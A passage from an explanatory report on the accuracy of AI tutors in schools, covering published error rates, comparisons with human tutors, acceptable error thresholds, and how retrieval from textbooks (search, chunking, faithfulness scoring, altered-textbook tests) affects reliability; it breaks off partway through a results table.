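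The second column is harder to interpret because another model did the scoring. Human marking is slow and expensive, so Al Hannan and colleagues trained a small model, FATE, to predict the marks that experts would give. They trained it on experts' marks and on a larger set of examples that Claude Opus 4.7 had written and labelled. They then tested FATE against known labels on whether a reply showed where the mistake was. It was right 91% of the time if "to some extent" counted as a yes, and 81% of the time if it had to tell "yes", "to some extent" and "no" apart.

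So FATE misjudges between one in eleven and one in five replies on this measure, and it marked 22 to 28% of the models' replies as failures. The true failure rate could easily be several points higher or lower, and the differences between the four models are too small to choose a product by. The gap between noticing and locating is about 20 points for every model, which is probably too large to come only from scoring errors. But a bias in FATE would affect all four models in the same way, so it may account for some of the gap.

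None of the four columns is an error rate, because a reply can get full marks in a column and still say something false. In one conversation, the tutor asks for the next smallest digit in 3591 after 1, and the student answers 9, with an explanation about place value. One reply says the 9 is in the hundreds place, when it is in the tens place, as the student had said. The human markers still gave this reply full marks for recognising the mistake, because the student had made one. A reply that fails to show where a mistake is may also contain nothing false. A good teacher sometimes says only that there is a mistake somewhere and lets the student look for it. Sending the student to the wrong line is much worse, but the scores don't distinguish between the two.

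### Results on K-12 question sets

Developers usually report accuracy on fixed sets of questions with known answers. In September 2026, Liang, Lin and colleagues released a family of open models trained for K-12 teaching and tested them on many such sets (*OmniEdu*). On K12-Bench, which tests knowledge of how a school curriculum fits together, their largest model scored 63.1% when an answer had to match exactly and 76.7% on a measure that gives partial credit. The same answers therefore imply an error rate of about 37% or 23%, depending on the marking.

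The model also scored 85.9% on MathFish and 87.0% on EDUMATH, two other tests of how well models work with a curriculum. These scores are mainly useful for judging the risk of answers that are true but not what the course teaches. They don't measure how often the model would get pupils' factual questions wrong. Liang and colleagues found their model competitive with much larger commercial systems on several sets of school-level problems.

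Question sets are useful for comparing models, but they are a poor guide to how often a model will be wrong in a school. Each question in a set is complete and has an agreed answer, whereas pupils leave out part of the problem or mistype a number, and some paste in a photo of a worksheet.

### AI tutors compared with human tutors

On 1 December 2026 Tes, a British magazine for teachers, reported a study in which one AI tool struggled to give students high-quality feedback (*AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths*, 2026). The study is almost certainly the one Cambridge University Press & Assessment announced the same day in *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts*, which describes teaching maths with AI as "fast and largely accurate" but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. According to Tes, the researchers called the evidence base for AI tutors "lacking",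 while the UK government plans to provide them for disadvantaged students.

"Largely accurate" could describe an error rate of 0.5% or of 10%, so the phrase doesn't help much in judging how often these tools are wrong. The more useful finding is that the tool had difficulty with feedback. This fits with the results of Al Hannan and colleagues, whose four models identified mistakes but were much worse at making the next step clear.

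Students also did better with human teachers in what appears to be a separate trial, from the University of Cambridge. Ennion's *How can we… examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors* (2025) describes the design. Students at a sixth-form college worked on eight maths questions that were deliberately too hard for them, each with help from a human teacher, a simplified version of Khanmigo called Tutor Me, or the open internet. *AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 中国科学报, gives the results for 149 students aged 16 to 18. Those with the human teacher solved the most problems overall, although both the teacher and the AI gave only hints. Afterwards, 19% of the AI group said they felt stressed, compared with 6% of the teacher group and 32% of the web search group. The researchers warn that the trial took place in only one school.

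In the LearnLM trial, by contrast, 93.0% of pupils got the original question right at the second attempt after a chat with LearnLM, compared with 91.2% after a chat with a human tutor. On the first question of the next topic, 66.2% and 60.7% answered correctly, a difference of 5.5 points with an interval from −1.4 to +12.4. But an expert tutor improved a quarter of LearnLM's messages, while the human tutors worked without help. It therefore seems fairer to call this a comparison between tutors with AI and tutors without it. The trial provides little evidence about an AI tutor on its own, which is what the students in the Cambridge trial had.

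### What the rates would mean for one school

If 1,000 pupils at a school each ask an AI tutor 20 questions a week, they receive 20,000 answers a week. The table applies four published error rates to that total. The last column assumes a 35-week school year, in which each pupil receives 700 answers.

| Where the rate comes from | Error rate | Wrong answers in the school each week | Wrong answers per pupil each year |
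|---|---|---|---|
| LearnLM's maths drafts | 0.14% | 28 | 1 |
| GPT-5's replies to simulated maths students | 3.8% | 760 | 27 |
| GPT-4's comments on the Munich statistics exam | 7% | 1,400 | 49 |
| GPT-4o's feedback in the German Physics Olympiad | 20.3% | 4,060 | 142 |

The 145-fold gap between the error rates of LearnLM and GPT-4o in the table reflects different tasks as well as different models. LearnLM wrote short messages about multiple-choice maths and had the misconception explained to it. GPT-4o had to comment on students' own approaches to competition physics, and a comment counted as wrong if it contained any error. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are also old models by now. A good current model answering ordinary homework questions probably does much better than the bottom row, but it isn't safe to assume it would match the top row. LearnLM's figure of 28 wrong answers a week is also uncertain,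 with an interval from about 10 to 64.

For heavier use, No More Marking calculates that a pupil who exchanges 50 messages with a chatbot in every maths lesson, five lessons a week for 35 weeks, would see about 12 errors a year at LearnLM's error rate. It considers this enough to worry about, partly because pupils might start to doubt the chatbot when it is right.

### What error rate would be acceptable?

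There seems to be no generally accepted maximum error rate for AI tutors in schools. No More Marking is uneasy about a rate of 0.14% but doesn't say what rate it would accept. People tend to compare an AI tutor with something familiar, and whether they consider it accurate enough depends heavily on which comparison they choose.

The most natural comparison is with a teacher. If a tool makes no more mistakes than the person who would otherwise help the pupil, it is hard to object to it on grounds of accuracy. But hardly anyone has measured how often teachers are wrong. No More Marking guesses that an average teacher might make one error in every thousand things they say in class, and notes that the LearnLM trial did not report an error rate for the human tutors. Those tutors also worked by online chat, so a review of their messages would have given a direct comparison.

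Researchers have instead compared humans and models on the quality of their teaching. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (Abdulsalam and Aroyehun, 2025) compared how expert tutors, novice tutors and several models responded to the same moments in maths conversations, and concluded that the models come close to the experts. *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (Brazão, 2026) registers a larger UK trial that will also compare AI tutoring with expert human tutors. Its main outcome, pupils' progress on a standardised maths test, should show which kind of tutoring teaches more, but it won't measure how often each is wrong, since a tutor can raise test scores and still make mistakes.

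Others hold AI tutors to the standard of a textbook. No More Marking puts the error rate of textbooks, and of older tutoring software that follows fixed rules, at or close to zero, particularly once they reach a second edition. This is a reasonable thing to ask of a tool that replaces a textbook. As a general rule it seems too strict, and the LearnLM trial shows why. The pre-written hints in that trial were much like a textbook, since experts had prepared them in advance and every pupil who made a given mistake read the same words. Only 65% of pupils who read a hint got the question right at the second attempt, compared with 93% of those who chatted with LearnLM. A school that insisted on the textbook's error rate would have kept the hints and lost the better teaching. (The chats had human supervision, so this argument is weaker for a tutor working alone.)

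Accuracy alone does not produce learning. Barshay (2026) reports in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* that giving students Khanmigo did not improve their maths performance beyond what they achieved with Khan Academy's practice alone.

A third standard allows small slips but no serious errors. It matches how parents and teachers think, and it doesn't treat a misplaced emoji or clumsy rounding as equal to a false explanation. But someone has to define "serious" in advance. Dangerous advice about a chemistry experiment clearly qualifies. A plausible but wrong explanation of a regression result is a less clear case, although errors of this kind are much more common and pupils are less likely to notice them.

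Requiring no harmful or wrong answers is also very demanding. The LearnLM tutors found no harmful content in 3,617 messages, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about one in 1,200, which would mean 17 harmful messages a week in the school above. For a pupil who receives 700 answers a year to have a 90% chance of seeing no wrong ones, the error rate must be about 0.015%, or one in 6,600, which is roughly nine times lower than LearnLM's. No More Marking expects each further improvement to be hard, because going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy is often as difficult as getting to 90%.

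The most defensible standard is probably a limit that depends on what is at stake and on whether an adult checks the answers. What does the damage is an error that nobody catches. If a tool gives n answers with error rate p, and people catch a share c of the errors, then the number that get through is

n × p × (1 − c)

In the study by Li and colleagues, learners reported only about 15% of a chatbot's errors. If pupils catch the same share, a tool with an error rate of 0.14% leaves about 12 uncaught errors in every 10,000 answers. If a teacher reads every answer first and catches 90% of the errors, a tool with an error rate of 1.2% leaves the same number. On these assumptions, a tool that pupils use alone at home needs an error rate less than an eighth of that of a tool supervised by a teacher.

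The figure of nine in ten is an assumption, and a tired teacher who has read 40 correct messages in a row may catch far fewer errors. Reading every message also takes a lot of time, although the LearnLM tutors managed it for several pupils at once.

The acceptable error rate also depends on the stakes. A rate of 1% might be tolerable in a revision quiz that the class reviews together the next day, but it would be hard to defend in comments that count towards a grade, or when teaching pupils a new idea they will use for the rest of the year.

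The limit on errors would have to be strictest when students work with an AI tutor alone, but this is also where there is the least evidence. *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* (Langreo, 2026) describes a Stanford University research brief that sorts tutoring by how much a human is involved. According to the brief, there is robust evidence that human tutoring can be highly effective, early evidence that it works as well or better when an AI tool assists the tutor behind the scenes, and little research on students working with an AI tutor alone. In one study of students working alone with AI, 40 to 47% never used the platform, which made its effects hard to judge.

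## How does an AI answer from a textbook, and does that make it more reliable?

GPT Tutor rarely made mistakes in the Turkish trial because teachers had written a solution to every practice problem. Teachers can't do that for every question a pupil might ask, so some school tools search a textbook for each question instead, using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The search now works well, but how much more reliable it makes the answers is less clear, because most of the evidence comes from universities or general-knowledge quizzes, and several studies don't measure whether answers are true.

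Suppose a pupil asks a geography tool which country has the largest population, and page 112 of the class textbook contains these two sentences: "For decades China had the largest population in the world. In April 2023 India overtook it and became home to more people than any other country."

### Preparing the books

The school or its supplier first chooses the books and obtains the right to use them. Buying a class set generally doesn't include permission to copy the whole text into a database. Many researchers avoid this problem by using free textbooks from the publisher OpenStax. In *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education*, Shapiro and Lindemann (2026) describe CourseChat, a tutor for business undergraduates that uses copyrighted textbooks instead. It runs on two machines at their university, so neither the textbooks nor the students' conversations go to an outside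 company.

Software then turns the pages into plain text. This is fairly easy if the publisher supplies a digital file, and harder if the school has only scanned pages. Tables, formulas and figures cause the most trouble. Page 112 might also have a table of populations in 2023, with about 1,429 million for India and 1,426 million for China. If the software shifts one column by a row, the table will match countries with the wrong populations and support a wrong answer. The software may also lose a population map and keep only its caption.

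*When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten text-reading tools on 570 documents, a fifth of them from education. The best tool scored 88 out of 100 on ordinary text, 75 on formulas and 72 on tables. When a model answered from that tool's output instead of perfect text, its accuracy fell by 32 percentage points for pages with several columns and by 22 points for tables that ran across pages.

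The software can copy every character correctly and still change the meaning. In one contract, the writer had crossed out "ninety (90)" days and put "sixty (60)" instead. The software copied all the words but dropped the line through the old ones, which left two contradictory deadlines. A textbook that prints a common misconception with a line through it could cause the same problem. Sun and colleagues chose the kinds of document that cause the most failures, so the software should make fewer errors on a cleanly printed textbook.

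Charts were a particular weakness in an older test that included textbooks. *OCR Hinders RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared text extracted by several tools with text that people had corrected. The best tool's text lowered the overall answer score by 14%. On questions about charts, the score fell from 32.9 to 19.0.

The next step is to split the text into passages. Some current models could take in a whole textbook with each question, but this costs more, and Shapiro and Lindemann cite experiments in which models made poorer use of information in the middle of a long text. Passages vary from a paragraph to a page or more. LEA, a tutor for university courses that Rumble, Zarrin and colleagues (2026) describe in *Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)*, uses 500-token passages, each repeating the last 100 tokens of the one before.

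Splitting a textbook into passages at the wrong place can change the AI's answer. If one passage ends with "For decades China had the largest population in the world" and the next begins with "In April 2023 India overtook it", the first passage on its own supports the outdated answer "China", even though the textbook is up to date. Overlapping the passages makes this less likely because the repeated text will often contain both sentences.

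Splitting text into fixed lengths is a particular problem for material that has to stay together. In one of LEA's computing courses, the retrieved passages supported only 40% of the sentences in the tool's answers, compared with 61% and 56% in the other two courses. Rumble and colleagues suspect that the splitting cut through program code, though they did not test this. It could also break up a long worked example in a maths textbook.

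One alternative is to follow the book's own structure. *TeachMateGPT* (Faria, Moin and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that writes test questions for teachers, using a Class 8 science textbook from Bangladesh. The researchers split the book by chapter, lesson and section, kept passages in several sizes, and linked each passage to its neighbours so that the tool could fetch the surrounding text.

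Each passage also needs labels, such as "Grade 9, 2024 edition, page 112", so that the tool can leave out books for older pupils, prefer the current edition and tell the pupil where to look. It is easy to mislabel a passage without noticing. Shapiro and Lindemann, for example, had to record teaching modules separately from textbook chapters, because module 4 of a course may not match chapter 4 of its book.

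### Keyword search

The tool builds an index in advance so it can search quickly. For keyword search, this index lists which passages contain each word, much like the index at the back of a book. It also records how often the word appears in each passage.

The usual way to rank the passages is BM25 (the letters stand for "best matching"), a formula that grew out of work at City University in London in the 1980s. It gives a passage points for each word it shares with the question. Rare words earn more points than common ones. Repeating a word adds points, but each repetition adds less than the one before. Long passages lose some points, because they contain more words and so match more questions by chance. In symbols, the score of passage D for question Q is the sum, over the words in Q, of

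IDF × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L / A))

where f is the number of times the word appears in the passage, L is the length of the passage and A is the average length of all passages. The constants k and b control the effects of repetition and length, and typical values are k = 1.2 and b = 0.75. IDF, short for inverse document frequency, measures how rare the word is:

IDF = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

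where N is the number of passages and n is the number that contain the word.

Suppose the geography book has 600 passages, of which 300 contain "country", 60 contain "population" and 40 contain "largest". The three words then have IDFs of 0.69, 2.30 and 2.70. "Which", "has" and "the" appear in almost every passage, so they add almost nothing to the score. In a passage of average length, a word that appears once adds exactly its IDF. A second appearance of "population" would raise its contribution from 2.30 to 3.16, and further repetitions could never raise it above 5.05.

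With the unlucky cut on page 112, keyword search gives the outdated passage about China a score of 4.99 and the passage about India, which has the answer, only 0.69. The China passage contains "largest" and "population", but the only keyword in the India passage is "country", because the textbook's author wrote "more people than any other country" instead of "the largest population".

Keyword search works best with exact technical terms. A pupil who asks about "denitrification" will get the few passages that contain the word. It does badly when pupils misspell words or describe something whose name they don't know.

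### Search by meaning

To search by meaning, the tool uses a separate model, called an embedding model, to turn every passage into a long list of numbers, or vector. Developers train this model so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The tool turns the pupil's question into a vector in the same way and looks for the passages whose vectors point in the most similar direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

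cos(q, p) = (q1 × p1 + q2 × p2 + …) / (|q| × |p|)

Here q and p are the vectors for the question and the passage, and |q| is the length of q, which is the square root of q1² + q2² + … . The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the question is (3, 4) and the passage about India is (4, 3), both vectors have length 5 and their similarity is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96. A passage about soil with the vector (4, −3) has a similarity of (12 − 12) / 25 = 0. The passage about India therefore ranks high although it shares hardly any words with the question.

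The passage about China would also rank high, as would a page from the 2021 edition, because cosine similarity measures whether two texts are about the same thing. "China has the largest population" and "India has the largest population" are about the same thing, so their vectors are close together. The similarity score doesn't measure which statement is true, so the edition label matters, and it helps to retrieve several passages instead of one.

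### Combining the two, and searching a graph

Many tools run both searches and merge the rankings. Faria and colleagues use a formula called reciprocal rank fusion, in which each search r gives a passage

w / (k + rank)

points, and the tool adds up the points. The weight w sets how much each search counts, and the constant k (often 60) keeps a single first place from deciding everything. If the passage about India is 9th by keyword and 2nd by meaning, it gets 1/69 + 1/62 = 0.0306 with equal weights. A passage about Brazil's large population that is 2nd by keyword and 14th by meaning gets 1/62 + 1/74 = 0.0296 and ends up just below it.

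The two searches make up for each other's weaknesses. Faria and colleagues search by meaning to find related concepts, and by keyword to catch exact scientific terms that the search by meaning may miss.

*Aligning LLMs for the Classroom with Knowledge-Based Retrieval* (Jain, Cui and Chen, 2025) describes graph-based retrieval, in which a language model reads the whole book in advance and picks out people, places and concepts. These become points in a network, linked by their relationships. A geography book might yield "India", "China" and "birth rate", with "overtook" linking the first two. The model also writes a summary of each cluster of related points. To answer a question, a local search starts from the points nearest to it, while a global search combines summaries from the entire book.

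Jain and colleagues compared this with OpenAI's vector search on 3,176 questions about history, literature, science and computer science. Vector search generally gave more direct answers, and better answers to narrow factual questions. Global graph search gave fuller answers, particularly about themes that run through a whole book. GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, judged the answers, so these results are only a rough guide.

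A second test used the altered textbooks from Zheng and colleagues' study. Local graph search was the most accurate on the three longest books, while vector search did about as well or slightly better on the two shorter ones.

The graph is slow to build and use. Indexing each subject's texts, about 400,000 words, took 35 minutes and 4,000 calls to a language model, whereas the vector index took 11 seconds. Answers then took 5 seconds without the graph and 36 to 70 seconds with it, which is a long wait for a pupil in a lesson. A language model writes the graph, so its mistakes can enter the index before anyone asks a question. A graph seems unnecessary for a question like the one about population.

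### Writing the answer

The tool then combines instructions, the best few passages with their labels, and the pupil's question into a single text for the language model. The instructions might be to answer from the passages, cite the page and write for a 14-year-old. If the passages include both halves of page 112, a capable model should answer that India has the largest population and overtook China in April 2023, and cite page 112.

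Pupils usually ask follow-up questions, which can be too vague to search for on their own. The tool has to turn "When did that happen?" into something like "When did India overtake China in population?" before it searches. In CourseChat's tests, an early version kept the intended topic in about 35% of 360 follow-ups, and a better rewriting step raised this to 96% with the same language model writing the answers. Part of the 35% figure comes from testing the rewriting step alone.

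Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in their survey, *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, that errors can compound across the stages and become hard to trace. If text conversion, splitting, searching and writing each succeeded for 95% of questions, independently of the others, all four would succeed for only about 81%.

### How often does the search find the right page?

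The most detailed test of page-level search uses a university textbook, so it is only indirect evidence about schools. *Comparing RAG and GraphRAG for Page-Level Retrieval Question Answering* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a 628-page undergraduate introduction to pure mathematics. A language model wrote one question and answer for each page. Two of the researchers, who had studied from the book, removed the unsuitable pairs and kept 477. The table gives recall at k, the percentage of questions for which the page the question was written from was among the first k search results.

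| Search method | First result | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| voyage-3-large (meaning) | 68.6 | 91.0 | 95.8 | 99.4 |
| nv-embed-v2 (meaning) | 58.5 | 84.3 | 91.2 | 96.4 |
| BM25 (keywords) | 57.9 | 78.0 | 85.5 | 92.9 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large (meaning) | 54.9 | 81.1 | 89.3 | 93.3 |
| gte-large (meaning) | 46.1 | 71.1 | 79.9 | 88.1 |
| multilingual-e5 (meaning) | 45.7 | 70.2 | 79.5 | 87.0 |

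The relevant column depends on how the tool uses the results. If it sends the pupil to a single page, the best method picks the right page about two times in three. If it gives the model five pages, the right page is missing for only about one question in 24.

BM25 put the right page first more often than three of the five newer methods, and it needs no training and very little computing power. But the language model had written each question from the text of its page, and on average 72% of the words in a question also appeared on that page. Pupils don't reuse a page's words that much, so real questions would probably lower all of these figures, especially BM25's.

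Chen and colleagues also looked at the 150 questions for which the best method ranked the wrong page first. In 46% of these cases that page was within two pages of the right one, and in another 17% it was elsewhere in the same chapter. They argue that such near misses are often useful, since the page before a proof may contain the theorem being proved. That argument is reasonable for a student who is revising, but less so for a pupil who wants to check a fact and doesn't find it on the page cited. In 35% of the cases, or about one in nine of all the questions, the top-ranked page came from a different chapter, usually because the two chapters shared vocabulary.

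Graph search included the right page in its results for 84.5% or 91.4% of questions, depending on the language model it used. This was partly because it returned so much text, about 47,000 tokens per question, compared with 3,700 for the top five pages.

Some tools add a re-ranking step, in which another model reads the retrieved pages and reorders them. When Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose model, for this step, the best method's first-place score fell from 68.6% to 59.3%, and the model sometimes listed pages that the search had not returned. Re-ranking worked better in *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026), which used a model built to compare a question with a passage. Rewording the questions in the textbooks' terms also helped in that study, which may be relevant to pupils who don't yet know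 those terms.

### Do the answers get better?

Chen and colleagues measured answers by how many words they shared with the reference answer. Their score, called F1, combines precision (the share of the tool's words that appear in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that appear in the tool's answer):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-4o-mini scored 0.475 without the textbook and between 0.514 and 0.552 with it. The best result was a relative gain of 16%.

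This is weak evidence that more of the answers were correct. If the reference answer is "India overtook China in April 2023", the answer "India" scores only 0.29, while "China overtook India in April 2023" scores a perfect 1 because it uses the same words. GPT-4o-mini had also written the reference answers from the same pages, so giving it the page would bring its wording closer to the reference even if its answer was already correct. Chen and colleagues accept that word overlap is a poor measure for mathematics, where two correct answers may look different.

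They repeated the test with Qwen3.5-35B, an open model that a university can run on its own hardware. With the textbook, its score rose from 0.276 to 0.384, a relative gain of 39%. A model that learned less in training plausibly has more to gain from a textbook. But even with the textbook, Qwen3.5-35B scored lower on this measure than GPT-4o-mini did without one.

Very small models can even do worse with a textbook than without one. In *Towards an Efficient, Customizable, and Accessible AI Tutor*, Hevia, Arredondo and Kumar (2025) tested a model with 1.7 billion parameters for a tutor that would run without an internet connection. The model correctly answered 41.0% of multiple-choice questions in high-school and college biology on its own, and 33.0% when given two passages from biology textbooks.

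To test whether the passages were distracting the model, the researchers also told it the letter of the correct answer. It chose that letter 95.8% of the time without passages but only 73.1% with them, so the extra text was clearly a distraction. Qwen3.5-35B is about twenty times larger, which may be why the passages helped it. A school that wants a cheap tool for old laptops should probably test it with and without the textbook.

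Strict instructions can also lower accuracy. *In RAG We Trust* (2026) reports that, on a general-knowledge test, a model told to answer only from retrieved passages was about six points less accurate than the same model without passages. It failed on questions where the search had missed the relevant text. For example, it correctly named the team that the American footballer Colin Kaepernick had played for when it had no passages, but replied that it lacked the information when it had them. The questions were about famous people and things, and a model can usually answer such questions unaided, so the result is weak evidence about specialised course material.

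Whether looking things up helps also depends on the type of question. On maths word problems for schoolchildren, *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) finds that it was usually unnecessary and often unhelpful. The search returned worksheets, forum posts and product listings, which rarely helped with the arithmetic. A maths textbook would be a better source than these uncurated texts, but a pupil who asks why x = 4 is wrong needs someone to work through the algebra, and a page about equations may not help much.

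The more encouraging results come mostly from factual subjects. Retrieval significantly improved answers in the study of medical textbooks. *Potential for Enhanced Learning in Machine Learning Classes* (2026) cites a clinical system that was right 96.4% of the time, but it also cites reviews which found that the benefit depends on the relevance of the passages, the type of task and how researchers measure success. A capable model will probably answer factual questions that a textbook covers better with the book than without it, but the size of the gain for school subjects is unknown.

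### Do people prefer answers that stay close to the book?

An early study of school maths suggests that people value other qualities in an answer more than closeness to the textbook. Levonian, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Retrieval-augmented Generation to Improve Math Question-Answering*, took 51 real questions from an American online maths forum for school pupils, such as "what is monomial" and "How do I add line segments again??". For each question, their tool used cosine similarity to find the closest section of an OpenStax prealgebra textbook. GPT-3.5, now long outdated, then answered under three sets of instructions: one without the textbook section, one that let it use the section if relevant, and one that told it to refer to the section in its answer.

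Nine educators and designers of educational technology preferred the answers written when the model could choose whether to use the textbook section. They ranked the answers that had to refer to the book about the same as those written without it.

The most likely explanation is that the book often didn't fit the question. The researchers judged only a third of the retrieved sections to be at least partly relevant. Some questions came from algebra and geometry courses, which go beyond a prealgebra book. A model that must refer to an irrelevant section will write a worse answer. However, Levonian and colleagues found no significant link between the relevance of a section and how people ranked the answers, which weakens this explanation.

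The study did not measure whether the answers were correct, and no pupils took part. A pupil might also prefer an answer that is less useful for the exam. Still, the result is evidence against the assumption that tying a tool more closely to the textbook makes it better.

### Faithfulness scores and gaps in the corpus

Developers often report faithfulness as a score. A language model splits the tool's answer into separate claims and checks each one against the retrieved passages. The score is

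faithfulness = supported claims / all claims

If the tool replies that India has the largest population, overtook China in 2023 and has 22 official languages, and the passages support only the first two claims, the score is 2/3, or 0.67. The claim about languages lowers the score even if it is true. With the 2021 edition, the single claim "China has the largest population" would score a perfect 1.

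Rumble and colleagues used this score to evaluate LEA in three courses at Abertay University in Scotland. They had a language model write 660 questions, two for each detailed learning objective, whether or not the course materials covered the objective. The average faithfulness was 0.685 in a master's course on machine learning, 0.609 in an undergraduate computing course and 0.499 in a master's course on psychology.

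Where the materials did not cover an objective, the model could answer correctly from knowledge it gained in training and still get a low score. Rumble and colleagues call such an answer "correct-but-ungrounded". For example, if a geography course required pupils to explain population momentum but the textbook never mentioned it, a good explanation would score 0. The psychology result therefore does not show that half of the claims in those answers were false.

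The decline may also come from LEA's instructions, which the researchers had written and tuned for the machine-learning course and which may have suited psychology less well. The study can't show how much of the decline comes from gaps in the corpus, from the instructions or from real errors. To separate these causes, an expert would have to mark the unsupported claims as true or false.

Students' opinions can't establish whether the answers are reliable either, because learners often miss errors. All eight machine-learning students who answered a survey rated LEA's answers as accurate, although its passages did not support almost a third of the claims in the test for that course. The students may well have been right, since unsupported claims can be true.

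A low score can still be useful to a school. Rumble and colleagues suggest comparing a tool's scores on questions written from the learning objectives with its scores on questions written from the materials. If the tool does badly on the first set for a topic but well on the second, the textbook probably doesn't cover what the course requires, and a teacher can add a worksheet to the corpus.

Careful engineering can raise the faithfulness score considerably. Faria and colleagues report a score of 0.96 for their system, compared with 0.68 for a basic search-and-write tool. Their system writes test questions from a textbook and stops when the passages cover too little of the topic, which is easier than answering whatever a pupil asks.

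### A valid page reference with a wrong explanation

A page reference lets pupils and teachers check an answer, but it is not evidence that the answer matches the page. Shapiro and Lindemann examined ten of CourseChat's replies to questions about textbooks. Every citation led to a real source, but only three replies were fully supported. Two contradicted the source, one was only partly based on it, and four failed to use relevant passages in the corpus.

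The ten requests were chosen to look for problems, so these numbers don't show how often CourseChat makes errors in general. CourseChat also ran on a small open model with 8 billion parameters, and a leading model of 2026 would presumably misread less often.

A larger model did not remove the problem in their tests. The researchers tried one with 35 billion parameters and required it to quote its evidence word for word. Software then checked that each quotation appeared in the source. The model corrected several of the smaller model's mistakes, but one reply that passed the check quoted the source exactly and still explained it wrongly, turning a conditional benefit of holding cash into a guarantee.

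The same thing could easily happen in geography. A textbook might state that India's population will keep growing until the 2060s if birth rates fall as expected. A tool that leaves out the condition about birth rates misleads the pupil, even if it cites the right page. The pupil may open that page, see the same country and date, and accept the answer. Checking a citation properly means comparing the claim with the whole sentence in the textbook.

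CourseChat also shows a relevance score beside each source, which measures how well the passage matches the question. A pupil could easily take a high score to mean that the answer is probably right, so the interface has to explain that the score doesn't measure accuracy.

### What a school gains from a curated corpus

The most dependable benefit of answering from a textbook is control over which material the tool searches. CourseChat keeps a separate collection for each course, and in 480 test turns it never searched outside the selected course. A school could use the same method to stop the tool from retrieving A-level chemistry when it answers 12-year-olds. However, the model can still use what it learned in training, so its answers may include advanced or incorrect ideas.

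Traceability helps the people who maintain the tool at least as much as it helps pupils. In one set of tests, CourseChat found no suitable passage on 93 occasions. Some of these were deliberate refusals or follow-ups to quiz questions. The rest covered 24 topics. When the researchers reworded the questions more plainly, the search found evidence on 19 of them, which showed that the original wording had been the problem. The other five topics needed work on the materials or the index. A chatbot that answers from trained-in knowledge has no search results to check, so its developers have a harder time working out why an answer was wrong.

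Updating is also much simpler. When a new edition reports that India has overtaken China, the school can add it to the corpus the same day, without waiting for a new model. Someone still has to remove the old edition, or the search may return both. Staff also need to check any quiz questions or summaries written from the old text. CourseChat links each of its 435 prepared quiz questions to its source file and excerpt, so staff can find the ones a new edition affects.

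## What happens when the textbook and the model disagree?

Even after a new edition is added to the corpus, a pupil may get the old answer because the model still has it from training. Researchers call this difference between the current textbook and what the model learned a knowledge shift. In the main test of how school tools handle it, accuracy fell by 22 to 27 percentage points. Most of that loss probably came from searches that missed the right passage, rather than from models that had the passage and still answered wrong.

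### Why textbooks and models differ

Some differences arise because knowledge changes. Besides facts like India's population, Jain and colleagues mention historical interpretations and scientific names.

Other disagreements arise because schools simplify. A ten-year-old may learn that matter has three states, solid, liquid and gas, while a model trained on university texts may add plasma and several more. Chemistry pupils often first learn that electrons circle the nucleus in shells, a picture that later courses replace.

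Schools in different places also teach different things. Pupils in the United States learn that there are seven continents, while schools in much of Latin America count North and South America as one. A model trained mostly on English text will tend to answer seven. A newer model won't fix this, because the number of continents is a convention.

### A test built from altered textbooks

Real disagreements between textbooks and models are scattered and hard to collect, so researchers made artificial ones to test question-answering systems. *Assessing the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems in K-12 Educational Question Answering* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test as EduKDQA. Zheng and colleagues renamed it KnowShiftQA in the version they published in July 2025.

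The test has 3,005 multiple-choice questions: 873 in biology, 871 in history, 690 in geography, 347 in chemistry and 224 in physics. They come from 2,205 passages, averaging 437 words each, in five free textbooks. The test is labelled K-12, but OpenStax publishes the biology and chemistry books for introductory university courses, so parts of the test are harder reading than most school textbooks.

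The researchers broke each passage into simple facts, turned some of the facts into questions, and then changed the answers in the text. For example, the original biology book describes halophiles as "salt-loving" microbes found in the Great Salt Lake and the Dead Sea. The altered book describes them as "pressure-loving" microbes found in the Mariana Trench. The question asks what kind of environment halophiles live in, and the expected answer is high pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, did part of this work. Postgraduate students in language technology checked the results, and 90.5% of the questions passed, some after small corrections.

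There are five types of question:

- Simple direct questions need one fact from the passage, as in the halophile example.
- Multi-hop direct questions need two linked facts from the passage.
- Multi-hop distant questions also need two linked facts, but these are far apart in a passage of at least 200 words.
- Multi-hop implicit questions need an altered fact from the passage and another fact that the model has to supply from its training.
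- Distant implicit questions need facts that are far apart in the passage as well as a fact from training.

One implicit question is "Who discovered the radioactive element that is commonly found in uranium ores?" In the original book the element is polonium, so the answer is Marie Curie. The altered book replaces polonium with thorium, so the model has to take thorium from the book and recall that Jöns Jacob Berzelius discovered it. Zheng and colleagues used only well-known facts for the part the model must recall.

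Pupils might ask questions like this too, such as what the capital of the country with the largest population is. The textbook gives the country, India, and the model has to add the capital, New Delhi. An outdated model could answer "Beijing", and the pupil might not realise that the error was about population, because the answer doesn't mention China.

### How well did models use the right passage?

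Zheng and colleagues first gave each model the altered passage needed to answer each question, so this test did not involve search. The table shows, for five of the 16 models, the percentage of answers that matched the altered book.

| Model | Simple direct | Multi-hop direct | Multi-hop distant | Multi-hop implicit | Distant implicit | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 77.7 | 69.3 | 72.7 | 45.3 | 34.0 | 61.3 |
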